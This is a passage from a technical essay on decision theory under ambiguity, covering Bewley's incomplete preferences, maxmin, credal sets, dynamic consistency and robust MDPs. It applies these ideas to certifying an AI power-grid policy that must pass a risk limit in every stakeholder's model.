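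Now suppose that an association of local residents must also approve the policy. Its engineers worry less about the cable and the batteries than about faults in the AI controller, which would affect P and Q alike, and they trust the people who run the grid now. With their (invented) figures added, the yearly risks are:

| Policy | Operator's model | Regulator's model | Residents' model | Worst case |
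|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Q | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Coin flip | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| N | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The coin flip no longer beats N, because the residents consider N safer, and N doesn't beat the coin flip either. N therefore stays under inertia, although the operator and the regulator agree that it is over the limit.

Adding a party can only remove rankings of this kind. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, study a similar relation between events, in which one event is at least as likely as another only if every distribution in a set gives it at least as high a probability. In their model, one person perceives more ambiguity than another if she leaves more comparisons open, which happens when her set of distributions contains the other person's.

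For an investor, one of Bewley's main cases, the status quo usually means keeping the money, and turning down an uncertain venture puts the investor in no danger. The grid's status quo, however, has its own risk of blackouts. Inertia protects the residents from a change that they believe would raise this risk, but it leaves the operator and the regulator with a risk they believe they could have reduced.

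### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) fill the gaps in the ranking by judging each act by its worst case:

f ≽ g if and only if the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over all p in C is at least the minimum of E_p[u(g)] over all p in C.

The *maxmin* rule chooses the act whose minimum is highest. For the grid, this means choosing the policy whose highest risk across the parties' models is lowest. This ranking is complete. With three parties, the coin flip comes first at 1.1%, N comes second at 1.2%, and P and Q tie for last at 1.6%.

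Maxmin therefore replaces N with the coin flip, although the residents think this makes the grid more dangerous. It gives the status quo no special weight and ranks each policy only by the worst figure any party assigns it. The operator and the regulator both consider N worse than the residents consider the coin flip, so the coin flip ranks higher.

Mixing in some manual operation lowers the worst case further. If the AI system runs P and Q with probability 30% each and leaves the grid to people with probability 40%, the risk is 1.02% in all three models. No other mixture of the three policies has a lower worst case, so the maxmin choice can still fail the 1% limit. But if any available policy is admissible, the maxmin choice is too, because its worst case is at least as good.

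### Two relations, one set

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) treats the two rules as parts of a single decision. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong. The objective relation ≽* may leave some pairs of options unranked, but the subjective relation ≽ must rank every pair because she eventually has to choose.

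"Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model" suggests thinking of "being able to convince" as having a proof that starts from accepted facts and uses ordinary logic. Such a proof is close to a safety certificate. The paper also acknowledges that "inter-subjective" would be more accurate than "objective", since its definition depends on what people accept, not on what is true.

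They assume the following about the two relations:

- Both are transitive and continuous, and both rank f at least as high as g if f is at least as good in every state.
- The objective relation is complete for certain options (those that give the same lottery in every state) and satisfies independence.
- The subjective relation is complete for all options and satisfies *certainty independence*, which is independence restricted to mixtures with a certain option.

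The coin flip shows why the subjective relation need not satisfy full independence. With two parties, P and Q have the same worst case, 1.6%, so a maxmin decision-maker is indifferent between them. Independence would require her to stay indifferent after mixing each of them half and half with P. Mixing P with itself gives P, but mixing Q with P gives the coin flip, whose worst case is only 0.9%. The coin flip hedges against her uncertainty, so she can reasonably prefer it to P. Mixing with an option whose outcome is certain can't create a hedge for one policy and not for the other.

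Two more axioms link the relations. *Consistency* requires the subjective relation to respect every objective ranking: if f ≽* g, then f ≽ g. *Caution* applies when option f is certain. If another option g isn't objectively at least as good as f, the decision-maker must rank f at least as high as g (f ≽ g).

The theorem is that both relations satisfy all these axioms if and only if a single utility function and a single closed, convex set of distributions C exist such that ≽* is Bewley's relation for C and ≽ is the maxmin ranking for C. The set C is unique.

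P illustrates why the two axioms together force a worst-case evaluation. If a lottery has a known blackout risk of 1.6%, P is at least as good in both parties' models, so by consistency P ≽ the lottery. If the lottery's risk is 1.59% instead, P is no longer at least as good in the regulator's model, so by caution the lottery ≽ P. P is therefore at least as good as a known risk of 1.6% and no better than any lower known risk, so by continuity it is exactly as good as a known risk of 1.6%. The operator's figure of 0.2% does not affect the result. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, likewise describes caution as giving each act the lowest value that the objective relation allows.

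A slightly stronger axiom, *default to certainty*, makes the certain option strictly better whenever the caution axiom makes it at least as good. With this axiom, Gilboa and colleagues need to assume only that the subjective relation is complete, transitive and continuous. Certainty independence then follows from the other axioms.

### When the certain option is not safe

In this theory, an option is certain if its odds are the same in every state, whether or not it is safe. If the operator and the regulator are the only stakeholders, manual operation (N) is certain because both put its risk at 1.2%. P is worse than N in the regulator's model, so caution requires ranking N at least as high as P. This would hold even if the operator put the risk of P at 0.01% and the regulator put it at 1.21%.

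Caution is easier to accept when the certain option is harmless. Someone who turns down a doubtful investment and keeps her money can say that nobody proved the investment was worth making. That defence is weaker for N, because neither option was proved better and both parties have models in which N is over the limit. The axiom settles the tie in favour of N because the parties agree on its risk. Their agreement makes that risk easier to predict, but it doesn't make a blackout less likely.

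Caution also differs from inertia. Both favour N over P while N is the status quo, but if the grid already ran under P, inertia would keep P and caution would still favour N. A planner who wants to avoid unapproved changes therefore has a reason to adopt inertia, but not caution.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution is much more demanding than consistency, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an act only by its worst case. They consider dropping caution and keeping the other assumptions, including uncertainty aversion, the condition that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. The subjective relation is then still a maxmin ranking, but its set of distributions can be smaller than the objective one. Suppose that the subjective set contains only averages that give the operator's model a weight between 40% and 60%. The worst case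 for P is then

0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 1.6% = 1.04%,

and P ranks above N. Any subjective set that always gives the operator's model a weight above 2/7, or about 29%, has this effect. If the decision-maker also satisfies full independence, her set shrinks to a single distribution, and she maximises expected utility.

One person may choose a smaller set because they judge the extreme distributions far-fetched. The authors add that even what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, as when a statistician chooses a significance level. With several parties, shrinking the set means that somebody decides how far to discount the regulator's model, even though the regulator doesn't discount it at all.

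### Other ways to fill the gaps

The best known alternative to maxmin, *α-maxmin*, goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. It values an act at

α × (its lowest expected utility in C) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility in C),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Maxmin is the case in which α is 1. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, derive this rule as a completion of Bewley's relation. They keep the other axioms and replace caution with *security-potential dominance*, under which f ranks at least as high as g if it has both more security and more potential. Both terms depend on how an act compares objectively with certain options, so security corresponds to the worst case in C and potential to the best. P has more potential than N but less security, so this axiom doesn't settle their order, which then depends on α.

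Without the objective relation, a person's choices don't reveal α. In one of the authors' examples there are three states. One decision-maker uses an α of 1 and thinks the probability of the first state lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Another uses an α of 3/4 and thinks it lies between 1/6 and 5/6. Each values a bet that pays 1 in the first state at 1/3, since

¾ × 1/6 + ¼ × 5/6 = 1/3,

and they rank all other acts alike too. An observer can't tell whether she is watching a pessimist with a narrow range or a less pessimistic person with a wide one. The difference matters as soon as the two learn something, because the same news can then lead them to different rankings. This problem is smaller for an AI policy, because the parties have to put their models on the table and the set is therefore known.

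Cerreia-Vioglio keeps the aversion to uncertainty but makes it less extreme. His completions include *variational preferences*, which value an act at the minimum over p of

E_p[u(f)] + c(p),

where c is a plausibility function like Nakamura's, with lower values for more plausible distributions. For the grid, c(p) has the effect of subtracting an allowance from the risk in a less plausible model. If the regulator's model gets an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and the operator's gets none, P counts as 1.1% and N as 1.2%, so P ranks above N.

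Cerreia-Vioglio replaces caution with *weak caution*. For each certain option x, some certain option y, possibly better than x, must rank at least as high as every act that isn't objectively at least as good as x. Under caution, y is x itself. His main theorem also assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. A scale from 0 for a blackout to 1 for no blackout is bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the grid, although the formula still gives a ranking.

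Another option is to make the relation itself less demanding, which leaves fewer pairs unranked. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, rank f above g if f has both a better worst case and a better best case. They imagine a person with a pessimistic and an optimistic self who must agree. When both selves use the same set of distributions as Bewley's relation, their rule keeps all of Bewley's strict rankings and adds more. With three parties, the coin flip has a better worst case than N, 1.1% against 1.2%, but their best cases are equal at 0.9%, so neither policy wins. If the residents put N at 0.95% instead, the coin flip would win, even though the residents would still consider N safer. The rule compares only the best and worst cases, regardless of which party they come from, so a ranking can count as unanimous even if one party rejects it.

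The paper shows that α-maxmin can also complete this ranking, and applies it to a decision-maker who has to combine several experts' opinions.

Under the opposite rule to Bewley's, f is at least as good as g if *some* distribution in the set supports this. Such preferences, which Lehrer and Teper (2011) call justifiable, are complete but not always transitive. With two parties, N can be at least as good as P because the regulator thinks so, and P at least as good as the coin flip because the operator thinks so, even though neither party thinks N is at least as good as the coin flip.

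Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study the ground between the two poles, and their results also have a reading in terms of experts. Each expert has a set of distributions and is sure that f is at least as good as g if her whole set supports it. Consider two tests for ranking f at least as high as g:

- At least one expert is sure of it.
- Every expert has at least one distribution that supports it.

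Within this family of preferences, completeness amounts to accepting the ranking if f passes either test. A weak form of transitivity, which prevents reversals between certain options, amounts to requiring f to pass both. If each expert has a single distribution, as the operator and the regulator do, the first rule accepts the ranking when at least one expert supports it, and the second becomes Bewley's rule, which requires all experts to agree.

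### Evidence from experiments

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because experiments usually make people choose. Even if participants can say they are undecided, the experimenter still has to pay them. If a random draw determines the payment, participants may say they are undecided because they like randomising, not because they can't decide.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran experiments to separate these explanations. They used risky prospects, whose odds are known, and ambiguous prospects, whose odds are not. In the first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that don't fit maxmin, α-maxmin, or any other model with both complete preferences and certainty independence.

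Their second experiment used a task designed to distinguish incomplete preferences from complete preferences that violate certainty independence. Among the participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked randomising between risky and ambiguous prospects. The rest behaved consistently with both explanations. If the proportions hold across the experiments, incomplete preferences are the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants. Further experiments ruled out several other causes of the pattern, including mistakes, regret aversion and distorted weighting of probabilities. Changing the prize in the ambiguous prospect made no difference.

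This is reasonable evidence that some people have gaps in their preferences and that many don't choose as maxmin predicts. It is weaker evidence about inertia, the source of most of the testable predictions of Bewley's theory. To test inertia, Bewley proposed showing people a photograph of somebody whose age they didn't know and offering them a series of lotteries on that person's age, with each accepted lottery becoming the alternative to the next. He foresaw that people would soon expect another offer, whereas the strict version of inertia applies only to surprises.

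Gilboa and colleagues want their axioms to describe choices that people can justify, which may differ from the choices they make. Even so, they regard it as an empirical question which axioms people accept after hearing the arguments. Cettolin and Riedl's results don't settle that question, since a participant who violates an axiom might change her mind after someone explains it.

### One undecided person and several convinced ones

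The same formulas apply to one person and to several parties. Alon and Lehrer motivate their relation with both cases, one person with too little information and several people whose beliefs conflict. In either case, Bewley's relation is transitive and satisfies independence, a larger set of distributions leaves more pairs of policies unranked, and inertia prevents a series of swaps from ending in a policy that everyone considers worse. The maxmin choice also doesn't depend on who supplied the models.

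The set has a different meaning here. An undecided person includes a distribution in her set because she thinks it might be right, but the operator, at least as the example describes it, doesn't think the regulator's model might be right. Each party has complete preferences over the policies, and only the group's ranking has gaps. The two parties would also willingly bet against each other on the cable, which Bewley's hesitant people refuse to do.

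The idea of proof changes in a similar way. For Gilboa and colleagues, an objectively rational choice has a proof whose factual premises everybody accepts. When the coin flip beats N in both the operator's and the regulator's models, there are two proofs from contradictory premises, and each party accepts only one. Both parties still have a good reason to agree to the coin flip. But if a new study discredited one of the models, only the party that holds that model would lose its proof.

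The argument for caution is weakened most. It assumes a person who would be embarrassed to prefer an uncertain option without proof that it is at least as good as the certain one. An operator who prefers P to N has no reason to be embarrassed, because P is six times safer in its model. The operator might still accept maxmin as a fair way to settle a dispute, or as protection from other parties' mistakes in future decisions. But those are arguments about how people should share power, and they don't follow from the 2010 theorem.

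An undecided person who flips the coin between P and Q hedges against her own ignorance. The operator, however, estimates that the coin flip raises the risk from 0.2% under P to 0.9%, and the regulator estimates the same increase over Q. To get the other's agreement, each party accepts a higher risk than it thinks necessary.

The theorem also uses a single utility function. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the objective relation is complete for options whose odds are known, so any gaps come from beliefs, not tastes. This fits the operator and the regulator, who want to avoid the same blackouts, but not the two towns below the flood gate, each of which set a limit only for floods on its own side. The towns could disagree even when the odds are known, and the theorem doesn't cover gaps of that kind.

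An undecided person has no reason to deceive herself about which distributions she finds plausible, but parties who bargain may have reason to deceive each other. Bewley gives the example of wage bargaining at a firm whose prospects are hard to assess. The owners and employees can honestly disagree about what wage is fair, but either side can also pretend to hold a more convenient opinion, and an outsider can't tell the difference. He suggests that strikes and lockouts may serve to penalize such pretense. Under the unanimity rule, a party that overstates a risk in its world model faces no comparable penalty unless the parties add one.

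## Credal sets: which mixtures of the parties' models count

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that people use when they can't defend any single one. An event's *lower probability* is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. If the set contains the operator's and the regulator's models, a major blackout under P has a lower probability of 0.2% and an upper probability of 1.6%. The unanimity rule approves a policy when the upper probability of harm is within the limit.

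The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two numbers as prices. Someone with this credal set would pay up to €2 for a ticket worth €1,000 if a major blackout happens under P, would sell it for €16 or more, and wouldn't trade at prices in between. The philosopher Isaac Levi required credal sets to be *convex*, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. Even two models have infinitely many weighted averages, so a developer needs to know whether the verifier has to check them all.

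### Why the listed models are enough

For an ordinary limit on the probability of harm, it doesn't. Take weights w₁, …, wₙ that are at least zero and add up to 1. Let m_w be the model in which nature picks party i's model with probability wᵢ at the start and follows it from then on. If policy π passes in every party's model, then

φ(π, m_w) = w₁φ(π, m₁) + … + wₙφ(π, mₙ)

≤ w₁t + … + wₙt = t.

The policy therefore passes in every average too. The parties' own models are themselves averages, with all the weight on one party, so adding the averages to the set leaves the admissible policies unchanged. The argument also works for a minimum probability, such as a 99.9% chance that the hospitals keep their power. It even works for a conditional limit, such as a blackout probability of at most 5% if a cold spell comes. We can rewrite that limit as

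(probability of a cold spell with a blackout) − 5% × (probability of a cold spell) ≤ 0,

and the left-hand side averages across models in the same way.

The averages in this argument are of the probabilities each model gives to whole histories, not of the numbers inside the models. Suppose a grid goes down only if its cable and its batteries both fail, and the two failures are independent. One engineer gives the cable a 1% chance of failing and the batteries 50%, and another reverses these figures. Both put the risk of an outage at 0.5%, and every average of their models gives the same figure. But averaging the failure probabilities gives 25.5% for each component, and so 6.5% for both together. This produces a new model that the two original checks don't cover.

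The argument also fails for some specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to be a list of linear limits on the probabilities of reaching certain states, which is the easy case. They also allow *hyperproperties*, which compare several possible runs of a system and may not be linear in the model. A limit on variability is a simpler example of a nonlinear specification. Suppose the standard deviation of yearly outage time must be at most two hours so that hospitals can plan. One model predicts exactly two hours of outages every year and another predicts exactly ten. The standard deviation is zero in both, so the policy passes in both. In their equal-weight average, however, yearly outage time is two or ten hours with equal probability, so the standard deviation is four hours and the policy fails.

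A hospital that doesn't know which party's model is right can't ignore that failure, though two parties who are each sure of their own model could, since both expect a predictable year. For a specification of this kind, the developer has to decide whether the averages belong in the set, because including them can change the verdict.

Averages also help find policies. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) shows how to find every undominated option when a finite list of linear inequalities defines the available options, as it does for P, Q, N and their mixtures. An option is undominated exactly when it is best under some average that gives every model a positive weight (more generally, under some distribution in the interior of the set). For the operator and the regulator, N is never safest. P is safest if the operator's model has more than half of the weight, and Q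 is safest if the regulator's does. With equal weights, P, Q and all mixtures of the two tie at 0.9%.

### When each party holds a set of models

A party may be unsure which model is right. Let r be the probability that the regulator's model is right and the cable is the weak point. The risk is then 0.2% + 1.4% × r under P and 1.6% − 1.4% × r under Q. So far, the operator has assumed r = 0 and the regulator r = 1. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example of overlapping ranges, that the operator considers any r from 10% to 60% plausible and the regulator any r from 40% to 90%.

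If a policy has to pass in every model that any party finds plausible, the relevant set is the *union* of the parties' sets. A planner could instead use the *intersection*, which contains the models that all parties find plausible. The planner could also fix a weight for each party and include every weighted average of one model from each party's set, or include all weighted averages of the models in the union, which form its *convex hull*. The last column of the table gives the probabilities of P for which a coin toss between P and Q is admissible.

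| Combined set | Range of r | Highest risk under P, and under Q | Admissible probability of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 40–60% | 1.04% | 14–86% |
| Averages with equal weights | 25–75% | 1.25% | 36–64% |
| Union | 10–90% | 1.46% | 41–59% |
| All weighted combinations | 10–90% | 1.46% | 41–59% |

By the averaging argument, the union and the convex hull admit the same policies under a linear specification, even if the union has gaps. The intersection admits at least as many policies, and usually more.

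If the parties' sets have no model in common, their intersection is empty and any condition on all its members holds trivially, so software that implemented the rule literally would approve every policy. This would happen in the original example, where each party has a single model and the two models differ. An empty intersection therefore has to count as a failure.

The intersection also gives more influence to confident parties. When a party narrows its range of distributions, it narrows the group's range too, and if it is certain of one distribution, the group can use only that one. Danan and colleagues describe such a person as "forcing her 'certitude' on the society". Under the union, a party gains influence by widening its range instead.

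### Which sets a group may use

Danan and colleagues derive these ways of combining sets from conditions on what a group should do when its members agree. They assume that the parties and the group all rank options by Bewley's relation. If the parties have separate interests, a group that follows every unanimous preference must then keep its set within the overlap of the parties' sets, as with the single planner discussed earlier. In their example, the French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under a European climate policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. The European Commission must then stay between 40% and 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the Commission would have to ignore one of the two governments. When every party has a single distribution, letting the group use a set doesn't remove the earlier impossibility.

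They therefore restrict the condition to *common-taste* options, which are options whose possible outcomes all parties value in the same way, apart from the scale. Write Cᵢ for party i's set, C₀ for the group's set, and uᵢ and u₀ for the utility functions. Suppose that there are two outcomes that all parties rank in the same strict order. The theorem is that the group follows every unanimous preference between common-taste options if and only if

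- u₀ is a weighted sum of the uᵢ plus a constant, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and
- C₀ lies within the convex hull of C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.

Under this condition, the Commission may use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, and narrowing the French range to 10–30% makes no difference.

The theorem applies to the grid as long as the parties judge policies only by whether a major blackout happens. The group can't go outside the hull because it could then go against a preference that both parties share. For example, if the group used r = 95%, which is higher than either party considers plausible, it would put the risk of Q at 0.27%. The risk is at least 0.34% under every distribution that either party finds plausible. Both parties would therefore prefer a lottery with a known blackout risk of 0.3% to Q, but the group would prefer Q.

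A group that satisfies the condition also follows every shared preference that each party would keep under any other party's beliefs, which is the unanimity Pareto criterion extended to sets of beliefs. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong is the special case in which every party has one belief and the group keeps the whole hull. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) reaches a similar result, that when each party has a single belief and the group uses maxmin, the group's set can contain only weighted averages of the parties' beliefs.

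However, any closed, convex part of the hull satisfies the theorem, even a single point. The theorem therefore allows the unanimity rule, averaging the models, and relying only on the operator. It even allows the group to approve a policy that no party can approve. With the ranges in the table, P may carry a 1.04% risk according to the operator and 1.46% according to the regulator, so both reject it. But a group that used only r = 50% would put the risk at 0.9% and approve P.

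Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a second condition. If no party considers f at least as good as g, and f and g are common-taste options, the group mustn't consider f at least as good as g either. If g is a lottery with a known 1% blackout risk, the condition forbids the group to approve a policy that every party rejects. (Without the restriction to common tastes, the condition is far too strong. If the parties have separate interests, it forces the group to ignore the interests of all but one of them even when they share the same set, unless that set contains only one distribution.)

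Their theorem gives a lower bound on the group's set. For any choice of one distribution from each party's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the chosen distributions. If the chosen distributions all have r = 55%, their only possible average is 55%, so the group must include it. The same argument applies to every value from 40% to 60%, and P fails at 60%. Together, the two theorems let the group use any range that contains 40–60% and stays within 10–90%. If all parties have the same set, the group must use exactly that set, whereas Danan and colleagues' condition alone would let it keep a single convenient distribution.

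The lower bound is weakest when the parties disagree most. In one of Kurata and Nakamura's examples, Ann puts the probability of a state between 60% and 80% and Bob between 20% and 30%. A group that used only 80% would violate the condition, but any single number from 30% to 60% satisfies it. If an operator is certain that r = 0 and a regulator is certain that r = 1, any single number satisfies it, including 0 or 1. Both theorems therefore allow the unanimity rule in the case that motivates it, but neither requires it. Choosing the whole hull needs a separate justification, such as each party's right to refuse.

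### Updating on evidence

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, which economists call *full Bayesian updating*. If the set is C and the observation is E, the new set is

C_E = {p(· | E) : p in C},

provided that every p in C gives E a positive probability. No distribution drops out for having predicted badly, unless the parties add a rule that removes it.

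Ten years of P without a major blackout, for example, multiply every distribution's odds on the operator's model by 1.15, the factor calculated earlier. The operator's range for r moves from 10–60% to about 9–57%, and the regulator's from 40–90% to about 37–89%. If a party starts with r at exactly 0 or 1, its r doesn't change.

Evidence can also widen the range for an event. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this *dilation* when it happens whichever way an observation turns out, and they studied its conditions in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). The coin toss between P and Q is an example. Before the toss, the risk is 0.9% in both original models and in every average of them. Afterwards the range is 0.2% to 1.6%, whether the coin selects P (heads) or Q (tails). Heads lowers the risk in the operator's model and raises it in the regulator's, so the set doesn't settle which way the result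 changes the risk.

A familiar result about single distributions is that free information is worth having before a final decision. Dilation conflicts with this result, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994). In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that dilation can persist in some models even as the amount of data grows without limit.

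### A plan that fails midway

Suppose the parties use maxmin with their original models and may reconsider after the toss. Beforehand they prefer the coin flip, at 0.9% risk, to manual operation (N), at 1.2%. After heads they choose N over P, whose worst case is 1.6%, and after tails they choose N over Q. They end up with N however the coin lands, although both parties consider N more dangerous than the coin flip. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, and it raises the risk in both models by 0.3 percentage points compared with carrying out the plan without looking at the coin.

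Bewley's relation doesn't reverse itself like this. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, show that updating it consistently amounts to updating every distribution by Bayes' rule. If one option is better after every possible observation, it was already better at the start. But options that were ranked unanimously at the start can become incomparable after an observation, as P and N do after heads. The reversal appears when maxmin is then used to rank them.

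Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, give an example with an outside observation. A new virus may be deadly, harmless or an ordinary flu. Epidemiologists agree that the probability of a deadly virus is 1/3, but they put the probability of a harmless one anywhere from 1/90 to 59/90. A lockdown will make the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open will make it popular only if it isn't. All the experts therefore favour staying open, which has a 2/3 chance of making the government popular, against 1/3 for the lockdown. Then a test rules out the flu, and the probability that the virus is deadly now ranges from about 34% to 97%. In the worst case, the lockdown has about a 34% chance of making the government popular and staying open about 3%, so maxmin chooses the lockdown, which every expert opposed before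 the test.

A certificate issued before deployment has the same weakness. Its bound on the whole policy's risk, as calculated at the start, remains valid. But a party that reruns the verifier after an observation may get a figure above the limit, even though nobody made a mistake and no model has changed. The parties should therefore decide in advance whether the certificate covers the plan as a whole or must hold again at each review. If it must hold again, the specification needs a conditional limit for everything the parties might have observed by then, not just for the result of a coin toss. Checking the listed models is still enough, but fewer policies will pass.

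### Proposed repairs

Bastianello and colleagues enlarge the set by adding new experts. Each new expert combines one expert's probabilities for the possible observations with probabilities after each observation taken from any of the others. The worst case can therefore use a different model after each observation. The enlarged set is called the *rectangular hull*, and maxmin applied to it is dynamically consistent. The hull preserves every ranking that the original experts would share after an observation. It also preserves every ranking they share of options whose outcomes depend only on the observation. To build the hull, the planner has to know in advance what people will observe and when.

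For the grid, enlarging the set adds a model in which the weak point is the cable if the coin lands heads and the batteries if it lands tails. In this model the risk of the coin flip is 1.6%, so the parties choose N from the start. They are now consistent, but only because of a model that no party holds and hardly anyone would find credible, since a coin can't affect a cable. In the virus example, maxmin on the enlarged set chooses the lockdown from the start (a worst case of about 12% versus 4%), contrary to the unanimous advice of the original experts. I don't think consistency justifies enlarging the set when the models belong to parties and the rule is meant to respect their agreements.

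Faro and Lefort prefer to accept the inconsistency. They require consistency over time only for rankings based on hard evidence, not for forced choices. That is reasonable for one person's investments but awkward for a power grid, where operators need to know whether a policy will still be running in March.

Other proposals change how people plan or how they combine beliefs. In Siniscalchi's *consistent planning* (2011), people predict their own later choices and select the best plan that they will carry out. The parties would then treat the coin flip as equivalent to N, unless they could bind themselves to the result. Dietrich (2021) combines the experts' probabilities into a single distribution by a geometric average, which preserves dynamic consistency. But the averaging argument doesn't cover geometric averages. Suppose two models each give harm a probability of 1%. One gives 98% to a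 first harmless outcome and 1% to a second, and the other reverses these figures. The geometric average, rescaled to add up to 100%, gives harm a probability of about 4.8%.

Full Bayesian updating and the rectangular hull satisfy *consequentialism*, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that can no longer happen. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) drop this principle and let the update depend on the plan people originally chose.

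Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the world models in davidad's draft, also uses convex sets judged by their worst case, but it gives each member of a set an additional number for what the plan would have achieved in the branches that observations have ruled out. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory for agents with Knightian uncertainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work among the tools for modelling human behaviour as a set.

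After heads, the parties would thus still count the tails branch, in which the system would have run Q. Continuing with P gives 0.9% in both models, as before the toss. Switching to N gives ½ × 1.2% + ½ × 1.6% = 1.4% in the operator's model and 0.7% in the regulator's. The worst case for N is therefore 1.4%, so the parties keep to the plan and stay with P, without any invented experts. But the regulator then has to accept a policy that it puts at 1.6%, on the grounds that the coin could have landed tails.

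## Finding and certifying one policy for all models

To get approval under the unanimity rule, a developer has to find a policy that passes in every party's model, and a verifier then has to check it in each one. Checking is a routine computation that takes one run per party. Finding the policy is much harder, even with only two parties.

### Checking a policy

The verifier can check a policy exactly if the policy has *finite memory*. Such a policy stores one of finitely many notes about the past, such as "the cable has failed twice this month". One rule uses the current state and note to set the probability of each action, and another updates the note after each step. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) combines such a policy with an MDP into a *Markov chain*, a model with probabilities but no choices. Each state of the chain pairs an MDP state with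 a note, so 200 grid states and five notes give 1,000 chain states.

The verifier then computes x(s), the probability of harm starting from pair s. This is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 if it can no longer happen. For every other pair,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and the sum runs over all pairs s′. This gives one linear equation per pair, and computers solve such systems quickly. If the limit applies to a single year, the verifier works backwards from the last hour instead. Software such as Storm and Prism, two widely used model checkers, automates these calculations.

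Each party's model gives its own chain, so n parties need n runs of the check. If the parties share one specification, each can run the check on its own computers without showing its model to anyone else. The check is harder when the policy is a large neural network that reads long histories, because there are too many pairs to list. The verifier may then get only an interval for the risk.

Since checking doesn't depend on where the policy came from, the developer can search by any method, including an AI system that nobody trusts. The ARIA programme planned this division of labour. If the search fails, a policy that passes in every model may still exist.

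With a single model, finding the best policy is easy too. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes how linear programming finds the policy most likely to reach a target, in time polynomial in the size of the model. That policy needs neither memory nor randomisation, though for a yearly limit the state has to include the date. With several models, the best policy may need both memory and randomisation.

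### Robust MDPs

Replacing the parties' models with a larger set that has a convenient shape can make the search easier. In a *robust MDP*, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and judges each policy by its worst case in that set. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), date active research on these models to the mid-2000s. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the basic algorithms in 2005.

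The algorithms solve the *robust Bellman equation*:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

- s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is a possible next state.
- U(s, a) is the set of distributions over next states that the planner considers possible after action a in state s, and p is one of them.
- r(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward for moving from s to s′ by action a.
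- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.
- v(s) is the highest total reward that the planner can guarantee from s onwards.

The ordinary Bellman equation has a single known p in place of the minimum. *Robust value iteration* solves the equation by repeated improvement:

1. Start with any guess, such as v(s) = 0 for every state.
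2. For each state and action, find the p in U(s, a) that makes the sum smallest, using the current guess for v(s′).
3. Set v(s) to the largest of these results over all actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If γ is 0.95, ninety rounds leave less than 1% of the original error. The planner then chooses the action that attained the maximum in each state. If U(s, a) is just a list of the parties' distributions, step 2 takes one sum per party, so with ten parties each round takes about ten times as long as in an ordinary MDP.

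To apply this to the probability of a blackout within a year, the planner drops the rewards and the discount and lets V(s) be the probability of harm:

V(s) = min over a of max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′).

V is 1 once harm has happened and 0 if the year ends without it. The planner computes V for the last hour, then for the hour before, and so on back to the start of the year.

This method works only because the equation takes the worst p separately at each state and action, which is correct if the choice at one never restricts the choices at others. A set of models with this property is called *rectangular* because it contains every combination of the local choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of an x-coordinate from one range and a y-coordinate from another. In an *sa-rectangular* set, the worst case can be different for each state-action pair. In an *s-rectangular*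 set, it can be different for each state, but one choice has to cover all the actions available there.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without this property, if linear constraints can link the probabilities in different states, even checking one fixed policy is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reproduces the construction behind this result. The construction uses an MDP with only one action, so all the difficulty lies in finding the worst model, which amounts to determining whether a list of linear constraints has a solution in which every unknown is 0 or 1.

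A list of the parties' models usually isn't rectangular either, but checking it is still easy because the verifier has only n models to try. The hardness result matters if a party describes its uncertainty with constraints that link many states, such as a cap on the combined failure rate of all the power lines.

### A 19% risk that neither party believes in

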